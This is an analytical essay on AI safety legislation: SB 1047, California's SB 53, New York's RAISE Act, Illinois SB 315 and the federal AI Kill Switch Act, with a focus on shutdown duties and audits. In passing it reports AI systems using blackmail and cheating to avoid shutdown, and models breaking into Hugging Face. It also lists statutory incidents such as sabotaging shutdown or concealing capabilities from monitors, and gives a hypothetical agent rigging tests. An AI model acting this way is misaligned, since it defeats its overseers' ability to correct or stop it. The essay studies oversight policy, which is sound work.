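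The Chamber of Commerce had complained in June 2024 that the bill as a whole would be expensive to comply with, but it gave no figure for audits. An audit lasting weeks or months would have cost little compared with $100 million of computing power, though staff time and management attention would have added to the cost.

Auditors would also have seen trade secrets. To protect them, the bill would have let developers redact the public report and exempted the full one from public-records requests. But it did not require auditors to keep what they saw confidential, so until the agency wrote its rules, developers would have had to protect themselves by contract.

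### The companies' letters

Anthropic's letter of 21 August was the most detailed and most favourable of the company letters. Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Its main reason was that several developers already had safety frameworks, but nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about its own. Anthropic also named third-party auditors as one way to make regulation adaptable in a fast-moving field, so its criticism concerned how SB 1047 set up the audits. It particularly disliked requiring auditors to judge compliance with "reasonable care", which is closer to a legal opinion than to a check of records.

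The letter did not mention the developer's shutdown duty. In July, however, Anthropic had asked for section 22604 to be deleted because of its rules on identifying cloud customers. That would also have deleted the cluster operators' shutdown duty. The Legislature kept the section.

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). If he was right, we can infer little from OpenAI's opposition about its views on shutdown or audits. Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, according to a Reuters report on ThePrint, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable for developing AI. The U.S. Chamber of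 Commerce, the national business lobby, called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). By the time of the veto, Elon Musk had joined Anthropic in cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill in a three-page message that mentions neither shutdown nor audits and describes the developers' duties only as "certain safeguards and policies". He had three main complaints.

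The first was about which models the bill covered. Newsom thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. The bill's $100 million floor would have excluded cheaper models regardless of what they could do. But this argument favours extending the shutdown duty to more models and gives no reason to drop it for the large ones.

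He also objected that the bill took no account of how a system was used, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. This objection makes sense for rules about particular uses, such as medical advice or hiring, but it is a poor fit for a shutdown duty. The same weights on the same servers may be answering trivia questions and helping to run a hospital at the same moment, and a developer can't build a shutdown capability for the hospital's use alone.

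Newsom's last complaint was that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. Lofgren and Eshoo had made a similar objection, writing that there was no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law. This objection could apply to any of the bill's duties, including the audit, since no one had audited a frontier developer under a statute and there was no record to learn from. Newsom did not make that argument himself, and a first law on the subject could hardly have had such a record.

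Newsom accepted much of the case for regulation. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected the view, close to OpenAI's, that California had no role. His veto message does not make clear whether he would have signed a bill with the same shutdown duty and audit but a different way of choosing which models to cover.

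On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that three people would help the state develop "workable guardrails": the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom wanted them to provide the empirical analysis he had found missing from the bill, and he promised to keep working with the Legislature on the subject in its next session.

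## SB 53 and the RAISE Act, passed without a shutdown duty or a required audit

In 2025 the legislatures of California and New York passed laws on frontier models. Neither law requires a developer to be able to shut a model down or to hire an outside auditor. Legislators considered both ideas. In California they added weaker versions to a bill in July and removed them by early September.

### What Newsom's experts recommended

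The three experts whom Newsom appointed on the day of the veto led a working group that published its final report on 17 June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any bill. It recommends an approach called "trust but verify", in which developers report on their own models, because they know those models best, and someone independent checks what they report.

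Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while casting doubt on this in public, and oil companies did much the same with climate change. From this history, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that transparency alone "is often insufficient and requires supplementary verification mechanisms".

They mostly had in mind outside researchers testing models, which is different from an audit. They wanted legal protection for the thousands of independent researchers willing to look for flaws, because companies' terms of service often forbid such work. They also distinguished contractors hired by a developer from true third parties, who have no commercial ties to it. By that standard, the auditor in SB 1047, whom the developer would have chosen, was not fully independent. But checking whether staff could stop a model requires someone with access inside the company, usually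 under a contract. The report speaks well of third-party auditing in general and suggests that certified auditors could see information too sensitive to publish, but it doesn't explain how an audit would work.

None of the eight principles in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy concerns the ability to stop a model. The report comes closest when it discusses the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a Cornell graduate student released in 1988 and could not shut off. The worm compromised 5–10% of all machines on the internet within a day. Bommasani and colleagues drew the lesson that designers should build in safety early, before a system spreads. That lesson would have been a good argument for SB 1047's rule that developers must have a shutdown capability before training starts, but they did not use it that way. So when Wiener wrote his next bill, SB 53, he could cite the governor's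 experts in favour of outside checks, but not in favour of a shutdown duty.

### What the July amendments would have added

SB 53 passed the state Senate 37 to 0 and reached the Assembly in May. As of 8 July, the bill required any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol. It did not specify what standards the protocol had to meet.

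For a hearing on 16 July, Wiener then agreed to amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out in its analysis. One required a developer to state in its protocol whether it had "the ability to promptly shut down copies" of models that it "owned and controlled". The committee stressed that this was only a disclosure. A developer without the ability could comply by saying so. Like the final SB 1047, the requirement did not cover copies outside the developer's control.

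The amendment's disclosure requirement was also looser than SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown. It did not say "all copies", so a company that could stop its public service but not a version running in a partner's data centre could arguably have answered yes. It also did not mention halting a training run. "Promptly" was as vague as before, although the same clause required the developer to give a timeline for the steps it would take in a critical safety incident, so a company that listed shutdown among those steps would have disclosed how long it expected to need.

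A second amendment required an audit every year from 2030. The auditor had to report whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge. The developer had to hand over all the material the auditor reasonably needed. The audit team had to include someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in model safety.

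The committee added audits because it thought companies should not assess themselves, which it compared to letting students grade their own exams. It conceded that there were too few qualified auditors, and delayed the duty for four years so that the profession could grow. It also argued that creating demand for audits was a proper job for government. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the profession is immature, since auditing firms have little reason to train people for work that nobody has to buy. The committee approved the bill by 9 votes to 0 despite renewed industry objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

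Together, the two amendments would have made the shutdown statement part of the audit, because the statement was part of the protocol. But a developer that reported being unable to stop its models would still have passed.

The public would have learned little from the audit, however. The developer would have kept the full report, and the Attorney General would have received only a high-level summary, exempt from public-records requests. Once a year, the Attorney General would have published anonymised, aggregated information. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required each developer to publish a redacted version of its audit report.

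### What legislators cut, and why

PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, lists Assembly amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. By the last amendment, the bill no longer included the shutdown statement or the audit, and other provisions that bear on outside checks had become weaker.

| | After the July hearing | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down | Developer states whether it has it | No mention |
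| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Outside evaluators | Developer reports their findings, their access before release, their independence and any limits on what they can disclose | Developer summarises how far they were involved |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protection from retaliation | No protection |
| Theft of model weights | Always a critical safety incident | Only if it results in death or injury |

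In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave one reason for all the cuts: "to address opposition concerns". The audit is first on its list of cuts. The committee noted that the working group had emphasised independent evaluation, and it did not claim that the audit had been a bad idea.

The shutdown statement is not on the list. The nearest entry is "simplifying disclosure requirements". The July text required developers to describe everything in their protocols "in specific detail", while the final text requires them only to describe how they approach each topic. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations thanked legislators for changing the level of detail. So the shutdown statement was probably dropped along with many other details, but this is an inference. The objections the committee reprinted do not mention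 shutdown.

People who test or audit models are often contractors. A contractor who discovers that a company cannot stop its model, and tells the authorities, has less protection under the enacted law than they would have had under the July text.

The California Assembly passed the final text of SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The bill became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047.

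### What SB 53 requires a developer to say

The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework, the new name for the protocol, that covers ten topics. A summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) includes the two topics that matter most here.

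One is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and whether the developer's safeguards work. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to hire any. A company that wrote that it relied on its own staff would seem to have covered the topic, though a court might expect more explanation.

The other is how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. This is the closest the law comes to addressing shutdown, but a company could describe whom it would notify and how it would investigate without saying whether it could turn the model off. The definition of an incident also became narrower. Unless a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, an event counts only after someone has been harmed, and a shutdown is most useful before that happens.

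A developer can still choose to put a shutdown commitment in its framework. The law then requires the developer to comply with it, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether it could keep the commitment. The developer can also withdraw the commitment, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

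### The RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed both houses of the legislature in June 2025. An earlier version would have required an annual independent audit, and Bommasani and colleagues mentioned New York among the states considering such a requirement. The legislature dropped the requirement before the final vote.

In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called third-party audits "arguably the most significant difference" between the RAISE Act and SB 53, and used New York's example to support adding them in California. But New York had already dropped its audit requirement. The committee's footnote linked to the amended print known as A, and the legislature had passed a later print without the requirement. The committee compared the two bills again in September and did not mention audits. SB 53 had lost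 its own audits by then, so the contrast would have been sharper if New York had kept its requirement.

Neither comparison lists a shutdown duty in the New York bill. The bill differed from SB 53 in its reporting deadline and fines. It required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. Fines for breaking its transparency rules could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

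Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten act kept the 72-hour deadline and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and how they respond to critical safety incidents. As in California, they do not have to hire an assessor or say whether they can stop a model. Illinois later passed its own law, which requires an audit.

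### Whether disclosure is enough

The most straightforward argument for relying on disclosure is that it costs little, because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, companies already produce most of the information for their own use. Voluntary disclosure had also been poor. In a 2024 index that they cite, major developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks. A legal duty to publish could improve disclosure without requiring a new profession of auditors.

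Disclosure rules also let companies change their methods as the technology changes. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, contrasted that bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Audits could also give false assurance. Bommasani and colleagues caution that people may read pre-release safety tests as a guarantee that a model is safe. An audit opinion from an inexperienced firm could mislead people in the same way, and perhaps more so because it is signed.

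These arguments are stronger for some topics than for others. The California committee defended publishing capability thresholds, the points at which a developer considers a model dangerous, partly because outside experts could test the models against them. Anyone with access to a model can attempt this, but outsiders can't test a developer's claim that it can shut a model down, because the only test they could see would be an actual outage. This makes independent verification useful for shutdown claims.

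An unverified answer would still have been useful. A company has little reason to give a false "no". A knowingly false "yes" would have exposed it to a penalty, and employees could have reported the lie. Staff would also have had to find out the answer, which might have revealed a partner site that nobody had considered. But a "yes" from a company that sincerely overestimated its abilities would have looked the same as a "yes" from one that rehearsed every month. This kind of statement could therefore create the false assurance that critics fear from audits just as easily as an audit could.

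Security is a more serious objection to publishing details. The trade associations warned that the information developers had to submit could help criminals or foreign adversaries if the state did not protect it. For example, a published admission that a company needs two days to reach a partner's copy of its model would help an attacker. The July text allowed redactions for this reason, but the more a company redacted, the less the public would have learned. An auditor could have read the unredacted version, which is one reason auditing and disclosure work better together.

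The cost argument doesn't explain why legislators removed the shutdown statement. Saying whether a capability exists costs very little, far less than an audit, and the requirement left each company free to choose its methods. In July, Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, had even published a release in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio mentioned evidence that AI systems can resort to blackmail and cheating to avoid being shut down. On most topics SB 53 replaced verification with disclosure, but on shutdown it requires neither.

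The enforcement rules also give developers a reason to leave shutdown commitments out of their frameworks. Suppose one developer writes in its framework that it can stop every hosted copy within an hour, and a second writes nothing about shutdown. If both take three hours in an emergency, only the first has broken its own framework and risks a fine.

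## Illinois SB 315, which requires audits but no shutdown capability

Illinois kept the outside audit requirement that legislators in California and New York had dropped. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It is the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but it does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

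Most of the Act follows California's SB 53 and New York's rewritten RAISE Act. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a one-off audit when a developer first qualifies. But *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the audit among Illinois's additions to the template the three states share.

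### Which developers need an audit, and from when

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, which the Act defines by SB 53's thresholds of more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The operations include later fine-tuning, and the revenue includes that of affiliated companies. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but they do not need a framework or an auditor.

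The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties to have a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. For a developer that qualifies after that, the duties begin 90 days after it qualifies. For example, a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 qualifies on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty begins around the start of April. The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

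### What the auditor checks and may see

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework covering ten topics, much like California's list. Section 10 also covers reports on new models, regular summaries for the state about risks from internal use, and a ban on materially false statements about risk or compliance. The audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

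Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to an established set of rules for examining financial statements. Frontier AI has no such rules, and the Act doesn't direct a state agency to write them, as SB 1047 would have. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer picks and pays its auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient.

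The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, without redactions, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits suit a document as sensitive as a shutdown procedure, but they could leave the auditor with few working papers to support its opinion if anyone later questions it.

The signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess internal controls. It must also disclose the auditor's methodology, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. From these disclosures, a reader can tell whether the auditor watched a shutdown or only read a document about one. SB 1047 did not list methodology among the contents of its audit report.

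Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why. The same redactions apply when the Attorney General asks to see the report, whereas SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the full version on request.

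A developer that fails to hire an auditor, misrepresents its compliance or violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. The Attorney General must sue to collect the fine but does not have to show that anyone was harmed. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, and the developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

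### How the audit survived the legislature

In February 2025 Illinois Representative Daniel Didech, later the House sponsor of SB 315, had already proposed auditing developers against their own documents. His *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) would have had a "reputable third-party auditor" check every year whether a developer had complied with its own safety protocol. Another of his bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also included audits.

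On 11 May, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first full text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). It included little about auditors except that they should follow best practices. Two days later the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, told a committee that he saw nothing to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

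Edly-Allen rewrote the audit clause in a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, and the legislature enacted the rewritten version. Capitol News Illinois traces the amendments to recommendations and requests from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation.

| | 11 May text | Enacted text |
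|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None stated | Demonstrated competence |
| Financial ties | Not mentioned | Neither party may have an interest in the other |
| Findings | Any instances of noncompliance found | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
| Copy the Attorney General can request | Redacted only where federal law requires | Redacted for the same reasons as the public copy |

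Curran's objection led to a better rule on who can audit. The changes to the findings and to the Attorney General's copy favoured developers, and both matter for shutdown.

MeriTalk SLG reports that the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support, though OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI wanted the large states to converge on one set of rules that would work as a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism".

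Trade associations opposed the audit with arguments similar to those made in California. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) wrote to Edly-Allen that there were too few qualified auditors and no consensus on the standards they should follow. TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Writing for the trade association NetChoice, Bos (2026) called compliance impossible in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST* and asked Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike the audit clause.

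Bos is right that the Act provides no audit method and no way to certify auditors. But the Act does set standards for what audits should assess, contrary to her claim, because the auditor assesses the duties in section 10, including whether the developer follows its own framework. Her word "impossible" is also too strong, since Brundage and colleagues already considered basic audits achievable in January 2026, two years before the first audits under the Act.

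Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, complained about the cost to companies with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold mostly addresses this concern for now. Kudon argued that it would cover more companies as the industry grows, which is plausible, but a company with that much revenue can afford a lawyer.

### Where shutdown could come into an audit

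The Act does not require a developer to be able to shut down a model, or to disclose whether it can. It does cover emergencies in which someone would need to shut one down. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and a developer's framework must address models that get around oversight during internal use. A developer can cover both topics by describing its monitoring, testing and access controls, without mentioning shutdown.

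The Act also doesn't give any official the power to order a shutdown. Starting in 2027, it bars large developers from running a frontier model in Illinois unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This is its only ban on operating a model, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement must name three people the state can contact with questions, but they don't need any authority over the company's servers.

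A shutdown duty could arise indirectly, because the Act requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If a standards body wrote a standard for shutting down models, developers would have to account for it in some way. But the Act would still require only a description of the developer's approach, so a developer might explain that it had adopted other standards.

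Under SB 315, an auditor would examine shutdown only if the developer's framework made a commitment about it. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, who helped shape the bill, described the general problem to WTOP News, saying that a company can promise to do four things and do all four, and the auditor will confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world".

### Two developers, one weakness

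Suppose two developers have the same equipment, staff and contracts. Each can stop its model on its own servers in 40 minutes, but each has also licensed a copy to a cloud company, whose staff would need nine hours to stop that copy.

Developer A's framework commits it to stopping every hosted copy of a model, including those at partners' sites, within one hour of a decision to do so, and to rehearsing this twice a year. Developer B's framework explains how it would investigate a critical safety incident, whom it would notify and how it would choose countermeasures, but does not mention stopping a model. Their audit reports could contain the following.

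| Part of the report | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial compliance | Yes or no, depending on how much weight the auditor gives the partner's copy | Yes |
| Material deviations | The partner needs nine hours, not one; A's contract sets no response time; A should renegotiate it | None |
| Internal controls | Who can order a shutdown, and whether they can reach the partner at night | Who leads an incident investigation |
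| Methodology | Read drill logs and the partner's contract; perhaps watched a drill | Read the incident plan; interviewed staff |

The two companies are equally slow, but anyone comparing the two reports would think B was safer. The Attorney General could fine A up to $1 million for breaking its framework but could not fine B for the same delay.

A's report might also contain less than the table suggests. The Act does not define "substantially" or "material". If the partner's copy handles 2% of A's traffic, the auditor could decide that the delay is immaterial and leave it out, whereas the 11 May text would have required the auditor to list it. If the auditor does include it, A could reasonably argue for redacting the detail on cybersecurity grounds, and the Attorney General would receive the redacted copy too.

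The audit would still have helped A somewhat, because its managers would know about the nine hours. B's managers might not know, since nobody had a reason to time the partner.

If A had promised to stop "our models", the auditor would have to decide whether that wording covered a customer's fine-tuned copy. Under the 19 May amendment, the original developer would not have been responsible for versions that unaffiliated people create, but the enacted Act has no such clause and does not settle the question.

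A could also have promised to act "promptly". The Illinois Act lacks the safeguards against unclear protocols that were in SB 1047 and the July 2025 version of SB 53, so an auditor could accept nine hours as prompt and report no deviation.

### Promising less

The Illinois audit strengthens the reason SB 53 already gave developers to leave shutdown out of their frameworks. In California, A's slow partner would probably come to light only in a real emergency or through an employee, but in Illinois an outside auditor could find it in a yearly audit.

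After a bad finding, A can renegotiate its contract with the partner, which may cost money and take months, or it can edit the framework. The Act allows edits at any time, on the same terms as SB 53. The Act does not specify what period an audit covers, so if A deletes the one-hour commitment in November and the auditor starts in December, the auditor might check only the edited version.

It is hard to know how strongly developers will respond to this incentive. The maximum fine of $3 million is only 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for the largest. A published finding that a company can't stop its model on time would probably hurt the company more. But journalists and competitors would notice if a company deleted a shutdown commitment, and the company would have to explain why. Business customers may also prefer a supplier with a tested shutdown procedure. My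 guess is that most developers will keep some commitment but avoid putting a number in it, which would make the audit less useful without anyone having to defend a deletion.

### The case for auditing a company's own commitments

The approach still has advantages over writing the duties into the statute. A developer knows where copies of its model run and can set a realistic shutdown time for each site, which a legislature can't do. SB 1047 applied to every covered developer, and its drafters used the word "promptly" instead of setting a specific time.

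A specific commitment is also easier to audit than a general duty. An auditor can time a drill against a one-hour limit, but SB 1047's auditors would have had to judge "reasonable care". TechNet's complaint about subjective determinations therefore applies much more to a vague framework than to one with numerical limits.

This approach is also easier to pass because legislators do not have to agree on what a safe developer does. California's two attempts to require audits both failed, while no Illinois House member voted against annual audits. Other things helped, including the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies might have been less willing to support a law that dictated what they had to promise in their frameworks.

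The first two advantages depend on the developer choosing to be specific, and the Act gives it no reason to be specific about shutdown. A modest amendment would fix much of this by requiring every framework to state how long the developer needs to stop each model it hosts, including copies at partners' sites. B's auditor would then also have a figure to test. Legislators would not have to agree on a minimum standard, because B could write "nine hours" and pass, but its customers and the state could see the number unless B had grounds to redact it. The shutdown statement that California dropped in 2025 came close to this, and it would have been more useful with an audit like the one Illinois requires.

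The Act requires the emergency management agency to report every year from 2029 and include any updates to the law that it recommends, so the agency could recommend changes of this kind. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the bill a positive development, told Capitol News Illinois that the real question was whether such laws lead to stronger ones or lock in "relatively modest baseline accountability standards".

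Congress could also change what Illinois auditors examine. The Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state agency has designated as equivalent. That law must require independent audits, but the audits need only cover the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. The agency could insist on more before it designates a law. If it did not, a developer that chose the federal route might never have an auditor check its framework, including any commitment to shut a model down.

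## The federal shutdown bills of 2026

In 2026, members of Congress also put the shutdown duty and the outside audit in separate bills. A House bill and a Senate bill would each require developers to be able to shut down their models, and another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would deal with audits. None had become law by early December. The House shutdown bill would also let an official order a shutdown without first going to court, which neither the final SB 1047 nor the state laws allow.

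Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. But the copy on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. Lieu also had an earlier motive. In June, according to his office's press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models.

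### Which companies would have to comply

H.R. 9917 applies to companies that operate an AI system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it through a programming interface or hosted service. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

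SB 1047 put its main duties on whoever trained a model, while H.R. 9917 puts them on whoever runs it for others. Under H.R. 9917, a cloud company whose own staff run another firm's model and sell access to it has these duties if it earned $500 million from the model. SB 1047 possibly left this case uncovered. The bill's definition in H.R. 9917 also covers software companies with very large products built on someone else's model. Such a company can switch off its own product, but the model keeps running on the developer's servers.

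Read literally, the revenue test covers a company only if a system it runs now earned $500 million last year. Frontier developers replace their models often, so a company could fail the test in January because it may have retired the model that earned the money, and the new one has no revenue from the previous year. The bill requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so DHS could fix this by treating a whole product line as one system.

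DHS must consider how companies make model weights available when it updates the definitions, so it might later try to include open-weight models. Lieu said in August that the bill as written did not affect these models. He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change a downloaded model however they want, according to *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A company that only publishes weights would probably fall outside the definition because it hosts nothing. One that also sells access to the model could be covered for the copies it hosts.

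### The four capabilities

Within the same 90 days, DHS would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to "maintain a technical capability" to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or DHS identifies as posing a risk of a serious incident, or of a breach of the law or the terms of service;
- shut the system down.

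Stopping inference is the most useful of these, because ending users' access alone could leave the model running in the company's own tools. The bill does not define shutting down or explain how it differs from stopping inference. SB 1047's definition included training runs and derivatives, but H.R. 9917 mentions neither, so a company could argue that it does not have to be able to halt training.

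The bill also sets no speed for any of the four, whereas SB 1047 at least used the word "promptly". Because the bill requires a *technical* capability, it doesn't clearly cover staff who can be reached at night or a contract that obliges a partner to act.

The bill would not necessarily require developers to be able to throttle a model, or slow it down. Lieu's press release and Anadolu's explainer *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* both list throttling as a requirement, but the bill's text places it in a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" that DHS only has to consider when it writes the rule. The framework also includes disabling one of the model's features, suspending the model, and moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. Its name and the backup measure both resemble the proposals of O'Brien and colleagues.

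DHS would have good reason to include these options, because the bill requires emergency orders to be proportionate. If a company can only turn its model fully on or off, DHS may have to choose between issuing an excessive order and issuing none.

### Emergency orders

DHS can issue an order once it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. It must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and it acts through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. A covered incident is any of the following, if it happens outside structured testing:

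- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system concealing its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

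The last item has no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that rigs a test to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so DHS could treat fairly ordinary misbehaviour as a covered incident. The proportionality requirement would then be the main limit on the order.

The definition is narrow in other ways. A dangerous model that has not yet done anything is not an incident, so it is doubtful that DHS could have used this power in June. The definition also excludes testing, which is awkward because the break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. A model that has escaped a test is arguably no longer being tested, but the bill doesn't settle this. Lieu's office nevertheless claimed that the bill addresses both episodes.

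DHS might also learn of an attack only after it has ended, since companies have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

A company that receives an order has to carry it out itself. According to Anadolu, DHS gets no direct access to the servers. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. Because the company must preserve the weights, an order can't require it to destroy the model.

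The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. DHS has five days to decide, and if it does nothing, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill does not limit how long an order can last. It gives no right of appeal to the company's customers, whose products may have stopped working.

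After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, a company can be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. Two days of fines at the lower rate would exceed the $3 million maximum in Illinois. Twenty-five days at the higher rate would total $500 million, a year's qualifying revenue for the smallest company covered.

### A mechanism that nobody has tried

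H.R. 9917 requires companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, but not to prove in advance that they can. A company doesn't have to hire an auditor, hold a drill or certify anything. The bill doesn't require companies to submit systems for testing before deployment, although the campaign site 5 Calls tells supporters in *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* that it would. A crash test shows how a car performs before anyone is hurt, so Lieu's comparison of the bill to car crash testing doesn't fit well.

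DHS has to verify compliance only after it has issued an order and the company has confirmed that it complied. It must then do so "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". This is an outside check, since the company neither chooses nor pays DHS, but it establishes only that the company did what the order required. If DHS had ordered the company to halve the number of requests it accepted, the verification would show whether the company had done that, but not whether it could have stopped the model.

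DHS can subpoena documents and testimony and open an investigation without waiting for an incident, so it could ask every covered company for its shutdown procedures and drill records. A company with no drill records would not have broken any explicit requirement. DHS might argue that "maintaining" a capability includes testing it, and write drills into its rule. A company could reply that Congress would have mentioned drills if it had wanted them.

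The grace period makes the lack of a test more serious. Under subsection (e), a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose DHS orders a company to shut down a model on 1 March. The company stops its main servers that afternoon, but a software update in the autumn broke the cut-off at a second data centre, and no one has used it since. Engineers find the fault that evening and take until 8 March to repair it and stop the remaining copies. At $20 million a day, the penalty for those seven days would be up to $140 million. But the company fixed the defect within 30 days, so on the bill's wording it may owe nothing.

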